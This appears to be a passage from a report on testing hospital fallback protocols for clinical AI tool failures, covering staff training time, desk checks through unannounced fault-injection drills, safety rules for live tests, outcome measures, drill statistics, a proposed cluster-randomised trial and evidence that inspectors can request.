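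Night staff should have their one-hour sessions during a night shift, with cover from another ward, so they don't have to come in on a day off. Nights are unpredictable, so each session needs a spare date. A temporary nurse may work only one shift, so the five minutes of training at the start may be all she gets. She should not be in charge of the ward until she has done a full session, unless there is no alternative.

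The regular exercises would take 40 permanent staff about 150 hours a year in total. If they train in teams of five, two trainers would spend another 32 hours running 16 sessions. Together, this is a little over a quarter of the time needed to match the pilots, not counting preparation, extra practice after changes, or temporary staff. If that is too much, the ward could hold the full session once a year and keep the monthly two-minute exercises, which take 16 hours a year for the whole ward.

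## Testing whether the protocol works

During training, trainers help a team that gets stuck, so a team can finish a session even if it couldn't manage alone. In a test, observers stay silent unless someone is at risk, so that they can see where the protocol fails.

### Five tests, from a desk to a working ward

A hospital should start with the test that takes the least staff time, because errors such as a wrong telephone number can be found without taking a whole team off a ward.

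| Test | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk check | Someone who did not write the card follows every line alone | Wrong numbers, missing forms, unclear wording | Whether a team can finish in time |
| Tabletop exercise | Staff talk through a failure | Gaps and conflicts between plans | How long anything takes |
| Timed simulation | A team responds to a staged failure with fictitious patients | Speed, omitted steps, whether staff notice a silent fault | How staff cope with real work at the same time |
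| Planned outage | Staff work without the tool for a set period | Whether the fallback can carry a real workload | Whether staff would notice a failure |
| Unannounced failure injection | Staff meet a staged fault during a normal shift | Whether they notice and respond when nobody has warned them | How often the protocol fails, unless the hospital repeats the test many times |

A nurse from another ward could do the desk check of the sepsis card in about an hour. She would ring the three coordinators' numbers at 3 a.m., find the red button without pressing it, and look for the paper charts. The card's author is the wrong person to do it because she knows what she meant and may not notice what she left out.

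*Hospital Preparedness for Unplanned Information Technology Downtime Events* (2018), a toolkit from the Massachusetts General Hospital Center for Disaster Medicine, describes tabletop exercises as a low-stress way to find major gaps or conflicts. For example, three wards may discover that they all plan to borrow the same spare nurse. But because staff only talk through the plan, they won't learn that the nurse takes 20 minutes to arrive.

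A simulation can test whether people notice a silent failure. Willing, Dresen and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioral responses to a cyber attack in a hospital environment*, put 20 intensive-care nurses through a simulated attack on a German ward's patient monitors, which were not AI. Each nurse cared for three actors, helped by a colleague secretly working with the researchers. One by one, the actors' monitors falsely showed dangerously low blood pressure, although the actors said they felt well. No nurse rejected the readings at this stage. When all six monitors on the ward gave the same alarm, 12 nurses stopped trusting them. Of the other eight, four did nothing further and four gave treatment that would have harmed real patients. A tabletop exercise would probably not have revealed these responses, because staff would have been told that the monitors were wrong.

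Planned outages take little extra effort when the hospital has to switch a system off for maintenance anyway. But the MGH Center for Disaster Medicine points out that if maintenance always happens on Sunday nights, only the staff on that shift get the practice. A hospital could also switch a scan-sorting tool off for two hours on a weekday morning and compare the queue with the one predicted in its fallback plan.

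Airports have the most experience of injecting faults into live work. Their software adds pictures of guns, knives and bombs to X-ray images of real baggage, and many countries require this practice. Screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these threats, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). But when 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged about a third to be unrealistic, including 65% of those showing loose items in trays and 8% of those showing bags. One example was a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners may therefore catch some of the fakes because they look fake, in which case they would catch fewer than 88% of real threats. A hospital should copy its test errors from real incidents so that they are as hard to spot as real ones.

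Unannounced tests also expose faults in equipment and organisation. Stærk, Lauridsen and colleagues, in *In-situ simulations to detect patient safety threats during in-hospital cardiac arrest*, found almost one such fault per unannounced simulation and judged that most made treatment worse, for example by delaying it.

### Keeping live tests safe

An airport can insert false threats into live bag screening because a mistake usually leads only to a bag search. A false AI output could kill a patient, so a test should never plant one where a decision about a real patient would depend on it. A hospital can instead add a fictitious patient's medication list, with the warfarin missing, to the lists a pharmacist has to check. The software should stop that list from leaving the hospital whether or not the pharmacist notices the omission. Ward nurses know their patients and would notice if one existed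 only on paper, so testing them requires an actor to play the patient in a spare bed.

If a test withholds real sepsis alerts from a ward, someone outside the ward has to watch for them and call the ward immediately when one appears. The fallback must also be ready before the test starts, with enough staff on shift and paper charts in place.

Test material can end up in real work. In *Simulation safety first*, Raemer, Hannenberg and Mullen (2018) mention an incident in which clinics gave patients intravenous fluid made for simulations, possibly killing one. They recommend labelling supplies clearly and counting them before and after each session. The equivalent for an AI test is to list every fictitious record, order and message, and check off each one when deleting it.

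Bystanders can also mistake a test for a real event. Raemer and colleagues describe a participant who told the hospital operator about a cardiac arrest in a made-up room, which took hours to sort out. Brazil, Scott and colleagues (2022) report in *Developing a simulation safety policy for translational simulation programs in healthcare* that security staff at an Australian health service who did not know about a simulation forcibly restrained an actor. The service now appoints a safety officer for each exercise in a clinical area, briefs the participants and puts up signs. Signs would give away an unannounced test, so the hospital should warn the switchboard, security and the pharmacy instead. The safety officer should watch throughout and be able to end the test with an agreed phrase.

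Hospitals should also agree in advance when to cancel a test. The review *Health and safety considerations for healthcare simulation* lists such "no-go" rules as one way to protect patients. Most of the Canadian emergency departments in *Uncovering success stories* had them, and most brought in participants as extra staff so the normal shift could continue. *Design of simulation-based medical education* reports that 28% to 67% of unannounced simulations on working wards are cancelled. To complete 12 tests, a hospital should therefore schedule 17 to 37. Most of the cancelled tests will be on the busiest shifts, so the results will probably make the protocol look better than it is.

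Tests should also treat staff fairly. Willing's team told the nurses that the study was about improving workflows, then afterwards revealed its real purpose and reminded them that they could withdraw their data. Psychological support was available throughout. For routine tests, a hospital can be more open. In *Stroke Code From EMS to Thrombectomy*, organisers emailed all potential participants each month to say that simulations would take place, but not when. Rules on ethics review differ between countries, but a hospital should ask its ethics committee before it hides a test's purpose, records individuals or publishes the results.

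Every test needs a debrief, even if the test goes badly and everyone wants to get back to work. *Addressing under-appreciated risk in healthcare simulation* (O'Connor, O'Dea and Byrne, 2026) warns that people may assume an uncorrected error was the right action and repeat it with real patients.

### Six measures

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Time to notice | From the start of the fault until someone shows that they doubt the output |
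| Time to first correct action | From the start of the fault until someone takes a step that protects a patient |
| Omitted steps | Required steps the team never took, as a share of all required steps |
| Needless stops | Tests in which staff stopped a working tool, as a share of all tests with a working tool |
| Cases missed in the look-back | Planted errors that reviewers did not find, as a share of all planted errors |
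| Quality of work during fallback | Errors and completed cases per hour, compared with normal work |

Observers have to count the teams that never notice the AI's failure. If seven of ten teams notice after an average of 12 minutes and three never do, reporting only "12 minutes" leaves out the worst result. It is better to report how many teams acted within the time budget and how long the slowest of those teams took.

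Some tests need a tool that works properly, because a team that stopped the tool in every test would catch every fault. To test the look-back, the hospital can plant 20 errors in a copy of old medication lists without telling the reviewers how many there are. If the reviewers find 17, they have missed 15% of them. To check fallback work, a second clinician can repeat a sample of it.

### Evidence that proves little

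Attendance at training doesn't show that a protocol works, and even good scores in a simulation may not carry over to real work. *Education alone is rarely enough* describes a training programme for emergencies involving children in which teamwork scores rose from 42.8% to 57.5%, but concerns about coordination in real emergencies persisted.

Confidence ratings can mislead too. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily identified faults that caused a visible failure, but they often missed silent ones while feeling highly confident, in some cases because they ran only general checks or misread the evidence of a fault. A hospital would therefore learn very little from a survey asking nurses whether they feel ready to catch silent failures.

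A high completion rate may only mean that the exercise was easy. Bae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training*, report that 60 staff at a South Korean hospital completed all seven scenarios in a simulated computer outage. But the staff had trained beforehand, sat together in one computer room, and had all taken part in the previous year's exercise. The exercise showed that prepared people could do the work with the emergency software, but it didn't test whether a new nurse could manage at night. Its most useful result was probably a list of faults to fix, such as missing order categories in the emergency prescribing program.

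A completed protocol document is the weakest evidence that a protocol works, because it shows only that someone wrote it. It can also go out of date without anyone noticing. For example, Shelby warns that a firm may be tempted to cut its call centre below the size its fallback needs.

### How many drills are enough

Suppose a ward runs 20 realistic drills and the protocol works every time. The true failure rate could still be about 14%. If the protocol fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* drills in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

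**highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

| Drills, all successful | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

So the ward needs 59 successful drills to bring the limit down to 5%. If one drill fails, the ward needs 93 in total. The ward in the training schedule holds 16 full sessions a year, so 59 drills would take almost four years. By then, the tool, the card and many of the staff would have changed.

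Single steps are much easier to test than a whole protocol. Someone could ring the site coordinator twice a day at random times, making 59 calls in a month. But a protocol made of reliable steps can still be unreliable. If each of ten steps works 99% of the time, independently of the others, all ten will work only about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰).

A hospital can also pool drills across wards, for example by running five on each of 12. The 60 drills support the 5% limit for every ward only if all the wards have the same failure rate. Suppose the protocol never fails on 11 wards but fails 30% of the time on the twelfth, where most of the night staff are temporary. There is a 17% chance (0.7⁵) that all 60 drills succeed. The hospital would then be right that its average failure rate, which is 2.5%, is below 5%, but wrong about the twelfth ward. After five successful drills on that ward, a failure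 rate of up to 45% there is still plausible.

Pooling also assumes that the drills are independent and resemble real failures. If the same coordinator answers the phone in all 60, the hospital learns little about how her colleagues would respond. Drills held before an update to the tool or the card shouldn't count toward the total unless the change is trivial.

### The missing trial

One search of PubMed and one of arXiv, two large collections of research papers, found no published test of a protocol written for AI failure. Hospitals may have run tests that are in neither collection.

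Related research is thin as well. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* found only one study among 20 that tried an AI tool in a simulation before using it on patients. In it, 14 physicians worked through written cases and raised concerns about too many alerts and disruption to their work. The simulated cyberattack in Marsh-Armstrong, Pacheco and colleagues (2024), *Design and Pilot Study of a High-Fidelity Medical Simulation*, had one participant, a physician who successfully treated four patients without the hospital's computers. The exercise tested the physician's clinical skill, and the researchers left the testing of emergency response plans to future exercises. Most research on human oversight of AI is conceptual or based on artificial tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), so little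 of it shows what people do at work.

A randomised trial comparing the sepsis card with usual practice could fill part of this gap. It should randomise whole wards, because nurses on the same ward would share the card. Both groups would get an hour of training, because extra attention alone might improve performance. One group would practise with the card, while the other would learn about the tool's normal use and keep its existing outage plan.

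Each team would then face four simulated scenarios in random order:

| Scenario | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The alerts stop without any message | Response to a silent failure that the card covers |
| An alert shows another patient's blood result | Response to a contradiction |
| The tool works normally while a patient gets worse | Needless stops |
| Every alert arrives two hours late | Response to a failure that the card leaves out |

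The people who wrote the card should not write the scenarios, because they would probably choose failures that the card handles well. The researchers should also try the scenarios on other clinicians first. The Imperial College team did this before its intensive-care simulation, and the doctors in the pilot agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels, according to *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*.

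The main outcome could be the share of teams that correctly score all eight fictitious patients by hand within 30 minutes of the alerts stopping. Teams without the card can also achieve this, so teams don't score well merely by following the card. The six measures above would be secondary outcomes. Needless stops are especially important because a card that makes staff distrust a sound tool could do harm.

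To estimate the size of the trial, suppose that 50% of teams succeed with usual practice and 80% with the card. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of teams in each group is roughly

**(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.8, this gives 36 teams per group. But teams from the same ward tend to perform alike, so each extra team adds less information. With four teams per ward and a correlation of 0.1 between them, each group needs 1.3 times as many teams (1 + 3 × 0.1), or 47. Twelve wards per group would provide 48. At five people per team, the two groups need 480 staff in total, so several hospitals would have to run the trial together.

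Teams will know whether they have a card, but they need not be told which scenarios contain a fault. Assessors can work from the system's logs and the patients' charts, with ward names and any mention of the card removed. They should not watch video in which the card is visible. The statistician can analyse the groups as A and B and learn afterwards which group had the card. Repeating the scenarios six months later would show how much of any benefit lasts.

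The trial would show whether the card improves performance in a simulation. Real AI failures are probably too rare and varied for a trial of this size to measure whether the card reduces patient injuries.

### What an inspector should ask for

An inspector should visit at night or on a weekend and ask people on shift to demonstrate the protocol. Managers need to know it too. Shelby considers it an accountability gap when a senior manager cannot describe the fallback for a critical AI system. He also wants firms to define how inaccurate a system may become before they treat it as failed.

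| Evidence to request | Signs that the protocol exists only on paper |
|---|---|
| A temporary or newly arrived nurse says the memory items and finds the off switch | Only the manager can do it |
| The card on each ward, with its version number | Staff cannot find it, or wards have different versions |
| A log of calls to every number on the card, including calls at night | Nobody has rung the numbers, or they go unanswered |
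| The error rate at which staff must pause the tool, and the latest audit | The limit is blank, or monitoring covers only outages |
| Times from every test, including teams that never noticed the fault | The hospital has only an average, a completion rate or an attendance list |
| Results of tests with a working tool | No such tests exist, so nobody knows how often staff stop a sound tool |
| Dates and shifts of all tests, including cancelled ones | Every test took place on a weekday morning |
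| Staffing, queues and errors from the last time staff used the fallback | The plan relies on people, software or equipment the hospital no longer has |
| The result of a practice look-back | Nobody knows who holds the logs or when the vendor deletes them |
| Changes made after the last test, each with a name and a date | The report lists lessons, but the card and the ward are the same as before |
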